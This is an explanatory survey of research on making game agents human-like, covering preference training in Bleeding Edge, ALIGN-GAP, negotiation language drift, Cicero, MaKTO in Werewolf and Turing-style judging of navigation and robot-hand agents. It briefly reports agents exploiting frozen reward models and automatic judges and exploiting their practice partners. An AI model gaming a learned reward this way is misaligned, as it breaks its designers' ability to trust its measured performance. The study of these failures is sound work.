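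Other comparisons make it clearer that the judgements helped. On a fixed set of 162 situations, the trained agent did better than a clone with more than twice as many parameters. It also outperformed agents trained on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks. Those agents had mastered the simple tasks but coped badly with the range of instructions people gave.

All of these tests measured task success rather than human-likeness. In a separate tower-building experiment, the agent succeeded more often than humans after two rounds of feedback and retraining. The researchers wanted this result, but it means the agent differed from people in how often it failed. The trained agent also finished its tasks faster than the clone, which could have made its pace more or less like a person's.

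Abramson and colleagues also trained the solver with a cloned setter instead of the recordings. As in self-play, two agents generated the experience, but the reward still came from human judgements. This solver did about as well in live sessions as the one trained with the recordings, but worse on instructions that people had designed to be difficult.

### Choosing one route in *Bleeding Edge*

Preference training can also teach an agent to complete a task in a particular way when several would work. Jelley and colleagues studied this in *Bleeding Edge*, a game for two teams of four. Each player begins by running from one of four starting points to one of three jump pads, which takes about ten seconds. The pads launch players onto different parts of the main island, so the best choice can depend on where the opponents are. Human players use all three pads, but the researchers wanted an agent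 that always used the same one.

They first cloned 9,875 hours of recorded play, then fine-tuned the clone on 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad.

| Stage | Runs that reached a pad | Choice of pad |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 56% | All three, most often the middle one, as in human play |
| After fine-tuning | 89% | All three, more evenly |
| After preference training | Nearly 100% | Almost always the chosen pad |

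Differences between the recordings and the test probably explain much of the clone's failure. The recordings covered 13 characters and whole matches, while the test used one character and started the agent with no memory of what came before. Fine-tuning used only that character, and it also changed the agent's mix of routes because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of runs to each pad.

Training on the large dataset first still helped. An agent trained only on the 300 runs failed about 20% of the time, twice as often as the fine-tuned clone. When it missed a pad, it kept running into the wall behind the pad, because none of the 300 runs showed a player recovering from a miss. The fine-tuned clone could sometimes turn round and try again, a skill it must have kept from the larger dataset.

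The preferences in the final stage were synthetic, generated by a program instead of a person. The program ranked runs to the chosen pad first, runs to another pad second and failed runs last, and preferred shorter runs within each group. The reward model reused the agent's network to process the screen image, and needed only about 100 comparisons to predict the program's choices with 90% accuracy. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in under an hour.

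After about a day of reinforcement learning, the agent consistently took the left pad. This training deliberately removes human variety. If people used the three pads equally often, an agent that always went left would match a person's choice only a third of the time, and its KL divergence from the human mix would be log 3, or about 1.1. For a designer who wants a reliable route, that consistency is a success. The preference for shorter runs also discouraged the detours that the clone had copied from people.

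### Why the agent struggled to go right

The same procedure worked much less well for the right pad, which the agent reached in only about 40% of runs after a day of training.

Jelley and colleagues traced the problem to fine-tuning. Only 1% of the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to the right pad began at the two right-hand starting points, although half of all runs began there. So in half of its training, the agent almost never did what the reward model was supposed to encourage. An agent that could reach the pad only from the left-hand starting points would succeed at most half the time, not far above the observed 40%.

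The Minecraft agent that never learned to smelt ore may have had the same problem, since a reward can only reinforce behavior the agent tries. Fine-tuning made the agent more reliable but also removed some of the variety that later training needed.

The researchers fixed this with another round of cloning. They used the reward model to score the 1,000 runs it had trained on, then fine-tuned the agent on the best 20% before starting reinforcement learning. The agent now reached the right pad often enough to earn rewards, and training succeeded in the same time as before. Skipping the original fine-tuning also made left and right more equal, but the final success rate was lower.

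The lopsided runs also skewed some reward models. For comparison, the researchers built versions that processed the screen through a random, untrained layer. As these models were trained on more comparisons about the right pad, their accuracy fell to about 20%, well below chance. They may have learned to favour short runs from one left-hand starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to the right had begun.

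Synthetic preferences made these faults easier to find because the program's judgements were always consistent. Human designers would make mistakes and might disagree about the best route. An agent trained without a strong anchor could then adopt the majority's choice every time, as in the earlier example where 60% of judges preferred one style.

### ALIGN-GAP and learning from who played

Researchers can also train a reward model without asking anyone for an opinion, by labelling each clip according to whether a person or an agent produced it. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ALIGN-GAP, which starts with an agent that already earns high rewards in a game. The reward model then learns to score clips of human play above clips of the agent's play.

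With unlimited data, the ideal score for a piece of behaviour is the logarithm of its frequency in human play divided by its frequency in the agent's play. Suppose people attack half the time and the agent attacks 10% of the time. Attacking scores log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, and defending scores log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59. An agent that maximised only this score would attack every time. With a KL penalty towards the original agent and a λ of 1, the choice rule would instead give exactly the human mix of half attacking and half defending.

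ALIGN-GAP changes the reward in two other ways. It subtracts the score that the original agent's actions would have received in the same situations, so the agent gets little reward for human-like habits it already has. It also starts with the game's own reward and gradually replaces it with the learned one. Liu and colleagues found that an abrupt change could make the agent lose skills.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks with simulated robots and nine with the Atari games Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Alien, using only ten recorded episodes for each style. However, the "human" players in these tests were all artificial agents. For the robots, Liu and colleagues trained stand-in agents with altered rewards, such as one that valued moving forward ten times as much. For Atari, they took recordings from a Google archive of play by agents learning by reinforcement, and sorted them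 into styles by computer.

The main measure was the gap between an agent's game score and the score in the recordings it was supposed to match. ALIGN-GAP had the smallest gap in 17 of the 21 tasks. The table shows three Atari results, including one where ALIGN-GAP did not have the smallest gap.

| Game and style | Score in recordings | Original agent's score | Gap after cloning | Gap with learned reward alone | Gap with ALIGN-GAP |
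|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, A | 148 | 2,252 | 368 | 510 | 134 |
| Space Invaders, B | 431 | 656 | 180 | 60 | 96 |
| Alien, A | 460 | 3,069 | 328 | 178 | 56 |

Even when ALIGN-GAP ranked first, it could be a poor match for the play it was imitating. In Pac-Man, its gap of 134 means it scored nearly twice as much as that play. Two agents can also reach the same score in completely different ways, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

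The robot tasks allowed a better test, because the researchers could use the stand-in's altered reward to compare its behaviour with each agent's. By this measure, ALIGN-GAP came closest to the stand-in in ten of the 12 tasks. The other methods included cloning, further reinforcement learning on a mixture of old and new data, and training on the learned reward alone. Without the gradual change of reward, ALIGN-GAP never ranked higher than third. Human evaluations of the agents' movements gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.87.

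These experiments show that an agent can learn a different style from very few recordings, but they provide little evidence that it would learn a human style, because people may vary their play more than a stand-in trained on a single reward does.

### Three questions for judges

Researchers can ask judges three different questions about the same pair of clips, and each would train a different kind of agent.

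| Question | What the reward favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | Success at the task | Contractors judging Atari clips |
| Which do you like? | The judges' or designer's taste | The choice of pad in *Bleeding Edge*, with a program standing in for the designer |
| Which looks human? | Whatever judges take as a sign of a person | The ranking test of robot-hand agents by Guo and colleagues |

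A clumsy agent that walks into walls is likely to lose on all three questions, but the answers diverge when the agent is already competent. A perfect shot may look better but less human, and a judge who wants a relaxing game may prefer an opponent that misses more often than most people do.

Guo and colleagues used the third question only to test finished agents. In their ranking test, the behavioural clone won 43% of its comparisons and an agent trained only on reward won 14%. Each judge answered about 17 questions, far fewer than the 5,500 comparisons Christiano and colleagues used for each Atari game. Training on such answers would take many more judgements, unless the difference was as easy to learn as the choice of a jump pad.

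Training an agent on judgments of how human its play looks would reward it for matching the judges' beliefs about people, even when those beliefs are wrong. If judges believe that people hesitate before difficult jumps, an agent can gain by hesitating more often than people do. ALIGN-GAP's comparisons avoid this problem because they record who actually played. However, a reward model trained on them may pick up any difference between the recorded human play and the agent's play, including one that no player would notice.

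Few game studies, even from 2025 and 2026, measure human-likeness both before and after preference training, so it is hard to tell whether the training changed how human-like an agent is or only how often it succeeds. MaKTO, an agent for the conversational party game Werewolf, is a partial exception.

Some recent studies measure enjoyment and human-likeness separately. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three types of agent, none of which is known to have been trained on preferences. In one type, a language model made plans and a network trained by reinforcement learning carried them out. Nine participants chose this type as the most human-like, and it also had the highest average ratings for skill and enjoyment.

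The other two types had less consistent results. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without the language model won 1% of its games against human teams, while one controlled by a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of rules for choosing actions, won 13%. Yet five participants found the reinforcement-learning agent the most human-like, and one chose the behaviour-tree agent. None of the three agents averaged above the neutral point on the human-likeness scale.

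## Games played in natural language

An agent that moves oddly in a console game may still win, but an agent that has to persuade other players needs them to understand it. Word meanings are shared conventions, and training an agent against copies of itself can change them. Suppose two copies of a negotiating agent start using "hat" to mean "I accept your offer". They will close as many deals as before and earn the same reward, but a person will think the agent is asking for a hat. Researchers call this departure from human usage language drift.

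### Negotiating over books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, encountered the problem in a game in which two players chat about how to divide five to seven items. Each player has private values for the items, and these values total 10. At the end, both players enter the division they think they agreed on, and both score zero if the entries conflict or they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a model to imitate them.

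The model trained by imitation wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so the researchers trained it further by reinforcement learning, with its score as the reward. When they let both sides of the practice negotiations learn, the language diverged from human English. The paper gives no figures for those runs, so the extent of the divergence is unknown.

To prevent it, the researchers kept the practice partner fixed as the original clone and made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates. The results do not separate the effects of these two changes. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), a later negotiation study, also used a fixed clone as the partner.

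Lewis and colleagues also tested search. Before each message, the agent drafted ten replies, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the reply with the highest average score. Failed negotiations score zero in the table.

| Agent | Score against the clone | Score with people | Person's score | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Clone with reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
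| Clone with search | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning greatly raised the agent's average score against the clone but lowered its average score with people. With people, the trained agent scored slightly more than the clone when it reached a deal (6.4 points against 6.2), but it reached fewer deals. The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked on the clone, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

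The updates on human dialogues kept the wording close to human English, and perplexity on people's messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. The researchers had each agent rank 2,083 human messages and recorded the average position of the message the person had sent. The average was 522 for the clone, 518 after reinforcement learning and 844 for the clone with search. Search therefore changed the choice of messages far more than reinforcement learning did, yet the clone with search scored best with people. Lewis and colleagues point out that a message people would rarely choose may reflect a different strategy rather than worse English.

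The agent that used both methods wrote fluent sentences but sometimes broke a convention by opening a message with "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which frustrated people. In the human dialogues, messages that begin with "Deal" usually come just before the end, so the model may have learned that they make the other player accept. If so, it made the same mistake as the model of the share trader described earlier, treating a sign of success as a cause of it.

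### Human language before self-play

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, tested the order of supervised training and self-play in two cooperative games. In the first, a speaker describes an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and a listener has to reconstruct it. The vocabulary has 60 words, enough for one per value, so about 10⁸² codes would work equally well. The listener has to learn one particular code, generated by a program. In the second game, the listener uses an English caption to pick one photograph out of ten.

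In both games, using all the available examples for supervised training before starting self-play worked best. Suppose, for example, that self-play comes first and settles on "ba" for circle and "da" for square, but the supervised examples use "ba" for square and don't include "da". Supervised training then corrects "ba" but doesn't change "da", so both words mean square and neither means circle. Lowe and colleagues saw this happen in a version with ten words. If supervised training comes first, the agents learn that "ba" means square, and self-play then gives "da" the only remaining meaning, circle.

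Self-play can fill such gaps correctly only when the examples leave few possibilities. With three unknown words and three unused meanings, there are six ways to pair them, and the reward is no higher for the human pairing. In the photograph game, agents that started with 10,000 examples did much better with human captions than agents that started with 1,000.

A single switch from supervised training to self-play was also not enough in the photograph game, where it did much worse than alternating between the two. Most rounds of self-play reduced accuracy on the human captions, but accuracy rose above its earlier level after the next supervised round. The alternating schedules produced similar results. The tests used captions that people had already written, so no live speaker could react to the listener's mistakes.

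### How Cicero kept reward away from the wording

Meta's Cicero plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate privately in pairs before each turn. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022) trained Cicero's language model only to imitate people and used reinforcement learning only to choose orders. Their data came from 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included dialogue, with almost 13 million messages in total.

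To connect the two parts, the researchers labelled each recorded message with an "intent", the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation stopped there. The labels came from a separate model trained only on exchanges in which the players appeared to be honest, since a liar's later orders do not match the message. The language model then learned to write a message that fitted a given intent.

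During a game, Cicero works as follows:

1. A clone that reads the board and the messages predicts each player's orders.
2. A planner based on piKL-hedge adjusts the predictions, weighing what people usually do against what would benefit each player.
3. Cicero chooses its own orders, using a weaker human anchor than in its predictions of other players. For the player it is writing to, it picks the orders that would help Cicero most, out of those the player is likely to accept.
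4. The language model writes messages to match these intents.
5. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or give away too much.

The planner was trained through self-play without messages, because simulating conversations would have required an enormous amount of computation. The recorded orders reflected agreements people had made in conversation, so the human anchor carried some of that information. The copies never spoke to each other during this training, so they could not develop a private vocabulary.

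Planning also improved the messages. Experts judged 93% of messages written from an intent to be consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 83% when the model was given the board but no intent. Perplexity on human messages fell from 7.94 to 7.70. A cloned language model can still go wrong in long conversations because it imitates its own earlier messages, so one incoherent message makes another more likely. The filters were partly meant to catch such failures, but some errors still got through.

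Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league and ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while seven equal players would average 14.3% each. That is a fairer comparison than its opponents' average of 12.4%, which follows from Cicero's own score because the other six players share the remaining points.

Cicero sent 5,277 messages, and no player wrote anything during a game to suggest they thought it was a program, though one voiced a suspicion afterward. The site had told its users that it took part in AI research, but nobody asked the players to look for an agent in these games. Turns lasted only five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

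### Self-play with a pretrained language model

Lewis and colleagues' clone learned its English from a few thousand negotiations. A large language model has read vastly more human text, which may make its language harder to disturb. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested this by training GPT-3.5 on the same game of books, hats and balls. They set each player's reward to

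own score + w · (other player's score)

When w is 0, this is the original game, which mixes cooperation and competition. When w is 1, the players are partners, and when w is −1, one player's gain is the other's loss.

In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that earned above-average rewards. This training used no human negotiations and no penalty for departing from the original model. The researchers also collected 1,175 games between their models and people.

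| Game | With its own copy, before | With its own copy, after | With people, before | With people, best result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (maximum 10) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative (maximum 19) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The gains carried over to games with people, although self-play had no human partners. They came almost entirely from reaching more deals. In the mixed game, the share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Scores in completed deals with people did not rise over the rounds. The model had mainly learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, and Liao and colleagues found little sign that it had learned to bargain.

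Some evidence suggested drift. In the mixed game, conversations became shorter and the model used fewer different words, while in the cooperative game conversations grew longer and the vocabulary stayed the same or grew. Scores with people in the cooperative game also began to fall before the tenth round. In another experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on mixed games played by GPT-4. Between the second and third rounds of self-play, its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6, but its score with its own copy barely changed (5.8 to 5.6), so a developer who tested it only with copies would have had almost no warning of the drop.

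Training GPT-3.5 on only 300 of the human games that Lewis and colleagues had collected achieved about as much as all ten rounds of self-play. The model then scored 4.8 with people, and two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7. The study shows that brief self-play need not ruin a pretrained model's language, though longer training still could.

Self-play worked poorly in the strictly competitive game, where its theoretical guarantees are strongest. The models learned to reach agreements with copies of themselves but did not improve against GPT-4, and in early trials they routinely failed to agree with people. One likely reason is that a failed negotiation gives both players zero, the same as an even split, so the models had little incentive to agree.

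### MaKTO: cloned experts, mixed opponents and judged actions

In Werewolf, players win largely through what they say. Three of the nine players are secretly werewolves, who know one another and kill a player each night. The six villagers include a Seer who can check one player's identity each night, a Witch with one healing potion and one poison, and a Guard who can protect a player. By day, the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. The villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win by eliminating either all the ordinary villagers or all those with special roles.

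Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, trained an agent called MaKTO that comes close to combining all three training signals. They first trained models to imitate 331 games by 17 expert players, who had also written down the reasons for their decisions. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, then played games in which a varied pool of models, including GPT-4o and several other models trained by imitation, filled the different roles. The researchers labelled about 12,000 of the resulting actions and speeches as desirable and 8,000 as unacceptable, and trained the model on these labels.

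The labels did not come from human raters. Ye and colleagues used three sources:

- **Rules** covered night actions and votes. It was desirable for the Seer to find a werewolf, for example, and unacceptable to abstain from a vote.
- **Votes in the game** served as judgements of speeches. A werewolf's speech was desirable if the others did not vote that player out, and a Seer's was unacceptable if most villagers voted against the Seer.
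- **A language model** such as GPT-4o checked whether speeches contradicted the facts of the game.

These labels reward effective and consistent play. Human judgement enters them only through the rules the researchers wrote, so the last stage resembles RLHF in form but does not learn from people's preferences.

The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a good or bad label for each response, whereas most preference methods need pairs. It starts from the logarithm of how much more likely a response is under the agent than under a fixed reference policy τ, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

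r = log( π(response) / τ(response) )

With σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), the value of a response is

σ( β · (r − z) ) if it is desirable, and σ( β · (z − r) ) if it is unacceptable

where z is the average KL divergence between the agent and the reference, and β sets how sharply the value responds to changes in r. Training raises the total value, so desirable responses become more likely and unacceptable ones less likely. The gains shrink as the agent moves away from the reference. For a desirable response, raising β · (r − z) from 0 to 2 increases the value from 0.50 to 0.88, but going from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10. This gives the agent less and less reason to depart further from its cloned starting point.

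### Did the last stage make MaKTO less human-like?

Ye and colleagues tested both the clone and the finished agent. The table gives each agent's average win rate against a set of agents that included itself, and how often human players correctly identified it as AI. "Mix" combines a language model with a separate policy trained by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Average win rate | Identified as AI |
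|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 76.6% |
| Mix | 55.0% | 76.1% |
| Clone | 54.6% | 53.0% |
| MaKTO | 61.0% | 48.9% |

Mix and the clone won almost equally often, but people recognised Mix far more easily, so skill does not explain the differences in detection. The clone was already hard to identify before the judged actions were introduced. Much of its large advantage over GPT-4o probably comes from the expert games, although the two also use different underlying models.

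The further drop from 53.0% to 48.9% may be chance. The judges were 14 experienced players, who played 50 games in all and labelled every other participant as a person or an AI. If each judge gave one verdict per participant per game, there were at most 960 verdicts on AI players, divided among the four agents. Reliably detecting a four-point difference would take roughly 2,400 independent verdicts on each of the two agents. The result therefore gives no sign that the last stage made the agent easier to spot, but it is too imprecise to show that the agent became harder to spot.

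Judges identified MaKTO as AI 48.9% of the time, which Ye and colleagues count as passing a specialised Turing test because it is below the 50% expected from guessing. A better baseline is how often the same judges mistook real people for AI. If that rate were only 30%, for example, the judges would still have labelled MaKTO as AI more often than they did real people.

In a separate test on 51 recorded games, the last stage of training brought the agent closer to people in voting accuracy but further from them in how often it abstained. The share of villagers' votes that correctly went against werewolves rose from 71.1% for the clone to 73.8% for MaKTO, compared with 76.7% for people. MaKTO abstained in only 1.5% of votes, compared with 5.8% for the clone and 4.8% for people. This drop was expected, because the training labelled abstention as unacceptable.

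### Winning at Werewolf

MaKTO played 20 games in which it controlled every player on one side and people controlled the other. It won 12 of them, seven of ten as the werewolves and five of ten as the villagers. With so few games, a 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 36% to 81%. In another 30 games, people and various agents played on mixed teams. MaKTO won 61.8% (±8.3 points) of its games there, while the people averaged 54%. Both results are consistent with MaKTO being about as good as these players, or somewhat better.

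Experiments with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model show why the researchers avoided pure self-play. A version that practised only against copies of the clone beat that clone in 62% of games, but won only 44% against GPT-4o and 29% against Mix. The version trained in the mixed pool won 52% against the clone, but its average win rate was higher, at 53.4% compared with 48.3% for the self-play version. Lewis and colleagues' negotiator similarly learned to exploit its practice partner and then did worse with people.

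Labelling actions individually also helped. When the researchers instead labelled everything a winning team did as desirable and everything a losing team did as unacceptable, the average win rate fell from 54.5% to 45.8%, below the clone's 49.6%. A winning team may include a player who spoke badly, and training on the result alone rewards that player's speeches too.

Other Werewolf agents have relied more heavily on reward. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2024), Xu, Yu and colleagues had a language model propose several actions or statements and trained a small policy to choose among them. As with Cicero, reinforcement learning did not change the language model itself. In seven-player games with people, this agent won about as often as the average person.

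Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, also trained the language model itself, without using recorded human games. The model plays against itself and suggests several things to say at each point. A program groups these suggestions into a limited number of strategies, such as claiming to be the Seer. An algorithm developed for games with hidden information, such as poker, then calculates how often to use each strategy. The researchers use the results to form preferences between the suggested statements, and fine-tune the model on those preferences before the next round.

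At first, the werewolves sometimes admitted they were werewolves. By the third round, they had stopped and had learned to pose as the Seer and invent findings. Over the three rounds, the win rate against the final version of the agent rose from 54% to 73% for the werewolves and from 18% to 27% for the villagers. The 2024 agent won 47% of its games against the final version, with a margin of error of about ten points, so it is unclear whether the newer agent is stronger.

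Xu and colleagues measured success against other agents and did not report whether people found the new bluffs believable. They took their preferences from a solved model of the game, so training favoured any statement that worked on the agents taking part. MaKTO was also trained with labels that rewarded success, but it started from expert human speech and faced a wider range of opponents. In tests with people, its speeches still passed as human about half the time.

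## Judges who try to tell agents from people

The Werewolf players talked with MaKTO before deciding whether it was a person. In most tests of how an agent moves, the judges only watch. They usually see one clip of a person and one of an agent and guess which one shows the person, so 50% accuracy means they can't tell the two apart.

### The Navigation Turing Test

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) applied this design in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* to agents that navigate the map of a team combat game. In the task, which resembles the one in *Bleeding Edge*, a player starts on an island, jumps to the main map and runs to one of 16 possible targets. Agents had already mastered this kind of task, so judges could not identify them just by looking for the player that failed.

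The researchers trained two agents by reinforcement learning, without recordings of human play. Both received rewards for approaching and reaching the target, and a small penalty for each step. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, such as the target's direction and distance. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing the distance to surrounding surfaces.

Sixty employees, recruited through internal mailing lists, acted as judges. Half the judges compared people with the hybrid agent and the other half with the symbolic agent, in six trials each. They picked the person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% against the symbolic agent. Training for success had made the agents move skilfully, but people could still recognise the movement as artificial.

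Each judge also compared the two agents directly in four pairs of clips. Judges chose the hybrid agent as the more human-like in 78% of these comparisons in one group and 62% in the other, even though it was easier to tell from a person. A Bradley–Terry model, which places human-likeness on a single scale, would use the results against people to predict that judges choose the hybrid only about 39% of the time. Devlin and colleagues suggest that judgements may depend on what else a judge has just seen. The two groups also saw different clips of people, which may explain part of the mismatch.

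Collecting human judgements for every new version of an agent is slow, so Devlin and colleagues also trained six automatic judges to tell human play from agent play. The best were right 85% of the time, although they saw only the player's position. But none could reliably predict which of the two agents people would find more human-like. The researchers advise against using such a judge as a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit it, as agents did with the frozen reward models in Atari games.

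### Removing the signs that gave agents away

*How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022) analyses hundreds of judgements about an agent that people could not reliably distinguish from a person. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) explains more fully how such an agent was built and why judges decided as they did.

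The researchers began by watching the two older agents, which swung the camera wildly, often ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. The new agent had the hybrid agent's design but lost reward for each of these faults. A collision reduced its reward by 0.05, for example, while reaching the target added 1. The new agent also had six turning angles, the smallest 18 degrees, while the older agents could turn only 30, 45 or 90 degrees to either side.

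The researchers recruited judges online, 50 for each of the two older agents and 92 for the new one. The median judge correctly identified the person in five of six trials against either older agent, but in only three of six against the new one. All three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the target, so differences in skill don't explain the result.

Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy includes 50%. This standard is lenient because each judge's score can only be a multiple of one sixth. If every judge had a 55% chance of picking the person in each trial, the expected median would still be three out of six, or 50%. All 92 judges saw the same six pairs of clips, so having many judges doesn't show that those clips were typical of the agent.

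Even so, the new agent improved greatly on the older agents without imitating people. The researchers did not compare its paths with human ones, so it may have taken routes that people rarely take. They also changed the reward and the available turns together, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

The researchers sorted 395 of the judges' written explanations by the reasons they gave. Judges most often cited smoothness, which made up about 40% of the reasons for calling a clip human-like and 49% of the reasons for calling one artificial. They also mentioned whether the player seemed to be heading for a goal, responded to its surroundings or bumped into things.

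### Building an agent's movements from human ones

Milani and colleagues had to identify each fault before they could penalise it. Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), the method that Guo and colleagues used for their robot-hand agents, instead takes its movements from recordings. The tasks are opening a door, hammering a nail, turning a pen and moving a ball, with no opponent or partner to respond to. In its most successful version, MAQ works as follows:

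1. The researchers cut 22 human recordings of a task into overlapping stretches of nine consecutive actions.
2. An encoder network turns each stretch, together with the situation in which it began, into a list of numbers, e. The program then replaces e with the closest of 16 stored lists, known as the codebook.
3. A decoder network uses the chosen codebook entry and the situation to reconstruct the nine actions.
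4. Once these networks have been trained, a reinforcement-learning agent learns to choose codebook entries. The decoder turns each choice into nine actions, the hand performs them all, and the agent chooses again.

The networks in steps 2 and 3 learn by minimising

‖m − m′‖² + ‖sg(e) − eₖ‖² + 0.25 · ‖e − sg(eₖ)‖²

where m is the human movement, m′ is its reconstruction and eₖ is the chosen codebook entry. The marking sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, the second moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the third keeps the encoder's output near the entry.

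The MAQ agent still trains on the task's reward, but it can only use movements modelled on human ones. In the door task, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent pressed the handle with the back of its hand while pulling the door, whereas the MAQ agent gripped the handle, turned it and pulled.

### The 2026 successor and its 22 judges

A single codebook entry may have to cover many slightly different movements. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* introduces HiMAQ, which adds a second, more detailed codebook. In its best version, the agent chooses one of 64 detailed entries, and the program replaces it with the closest of 16 broader ones before decoding. The agent still has 16 movement patterns, but they fit the recordings better.

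The table compares both methods with three ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms. SAC learns only from its own attempts. IQL trains on human recordings before practising, and RLPD mixes recordings with its own attempts throughout. The similarity score uses dynamic time warping to compare sequences of situations. A score of 0 means the agent is as far from the held-out human recordings as a random agent, and 1 means it is as close as those recordings are to one another.

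| Agent | Task success | Similarity to human recordings | Mistaken for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural clone | 11% | 0.16 | 24% |
| SAC | 19% | −0.50 | 18% |
| SAC with MAQ | 28% | 0.56 | 33% |
| SAC with HiMAQ | 32% | 0.63 | 34% |
| IQL | 14% | 0.21 | 13% |
| IQL with MAQ | 39% | 0.64 | 32% |
| IQL with HiMAQ | 68% | 0.67 | 38% |
| RLPD | 68% | 0.11 | 25% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 52% | 0.56 | 37% |
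| RLPD with HiMAQ | 61% | 0.62 | 43% |

RLPD shows that including human recordings in the training data is not enough to produce human-like movement. Half its training data came from the recordings, but it could earn the reward without moving as the humans did, and its movements were almost as far from human ones as a random agent's.

Restricting the agent to human patterns made all three algorithms more human-like. SAC and IQL also succeeded more often, probably because they had fewer useless movements to try, but RLPD succeeded less often. Most of RLPD's gain in similarity does not depend on long stretches of movement. With stretches of only one action, RLPD with MAQ scored 0.46 for similarity, but it succeeded in just 25% of attempts.

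Part of RLPD's drop in success with MAQ came from the time limit. People took 451 steps on average to hammer in the nail, but the agents had only 200. RLPD alone drove it in with one hard blow and always succeeded. The MAQ version tapped it several times, as people do, and succeeded 56% of the time. Raising the limit to 450 steps increased its success rate to 72%, although the agent's distance from the human recordings also grew. Slowness can't be the whole explanation, because IQL with HiMAQ succeeded in 87% of attempts at this task.

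Based on the raw distances that Guo and colleagues list, the human recordings used for training would themselves average a similarity score of about 0.62, roughly the same as the best agents, so the agents' scores are better than they may look. Judges in that study still picked the person in about 65% of trials against the three MAQ agents, so they must have noticed things that this measure doesn't capture.

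### How far to trust the judges

In the HiMAQ study, 22 judges completed 24 trials each, or about 53 trials for each of the ten agents if they were evenly divided. The 43% result for RLPD with HiMAQ therefore has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is too wide to show whether judges could tell this agent from a person or whether it was more convincing than the MAQ version, at 37%.

The choice of clips also made the agents look better than they were. The researchers recorded 25 attempts by each agent at each task, ranked them by success and human-likeness, and showed judges only clips from the top five. They applied this rule to every agent, but it helps unreliable agents most, because an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five can appear to succeed every time. RLPD with HiMAQ moved the ball to its target in only 23% of attempts, so judges may never have seen it fail.

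When judges saw a failure, they often took it as a sign of a machine. Comments on the less human-like agents in the hammer task included "It threw the hammer" and "It fails the task." Failure was a useful clue in this experiment because all the human recordings showed successes. But real players fail too, so a test like this can reward an agent for making fewer mistakes than people do.

Judges also make mistakes about real people. In the pen task, only two of the 19 judges in the first MAQ study ranked the human clip as the most human-like, while five chose ordinary RLPD and six chose IQL with MAQ. In the HiMAQ study, one judge rejected a human clip because the hand overshot its target twice. The person was controlling the simulated hand remotely, which probably caused the overshooting. The recordings show how people move with that equipment, and a judge may have expected the movement of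 an ordinary hand.

Similar confusion arose in the navigation study, where Milani and colleagues asked judges in which clip the character moved more like a person in the real world. One judge objected that a long jump would hurt a real person, while another thought a distracted player would typically bump into a wall briefly. A collision can therefore count for or against an agent, depending on whether the judge imagines a person in the scene or a person holding a controller.

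The most accurate judges tended to associate smooth movement with people, while less accurate judges more often saw it as a sign of AI. Associating smoothness with people helped judges identify the older, jerky agents, but it would mislead them about an agent designed to move more smoothly than people. Experience with games did not make judges more accurate, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt about as sure of their answers with the symbolic agent as with the new one, although their median accuracy was 83% with the symbolic agent and 50% with the new one.

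Scores in ranking tests also depend on which agents take part. RLPD with MAQ won 71% of its comparisons in the first study but only 48% in the second, which replaced the weaker agents with HiMAQ versions. The win rate for human clips barely changed.

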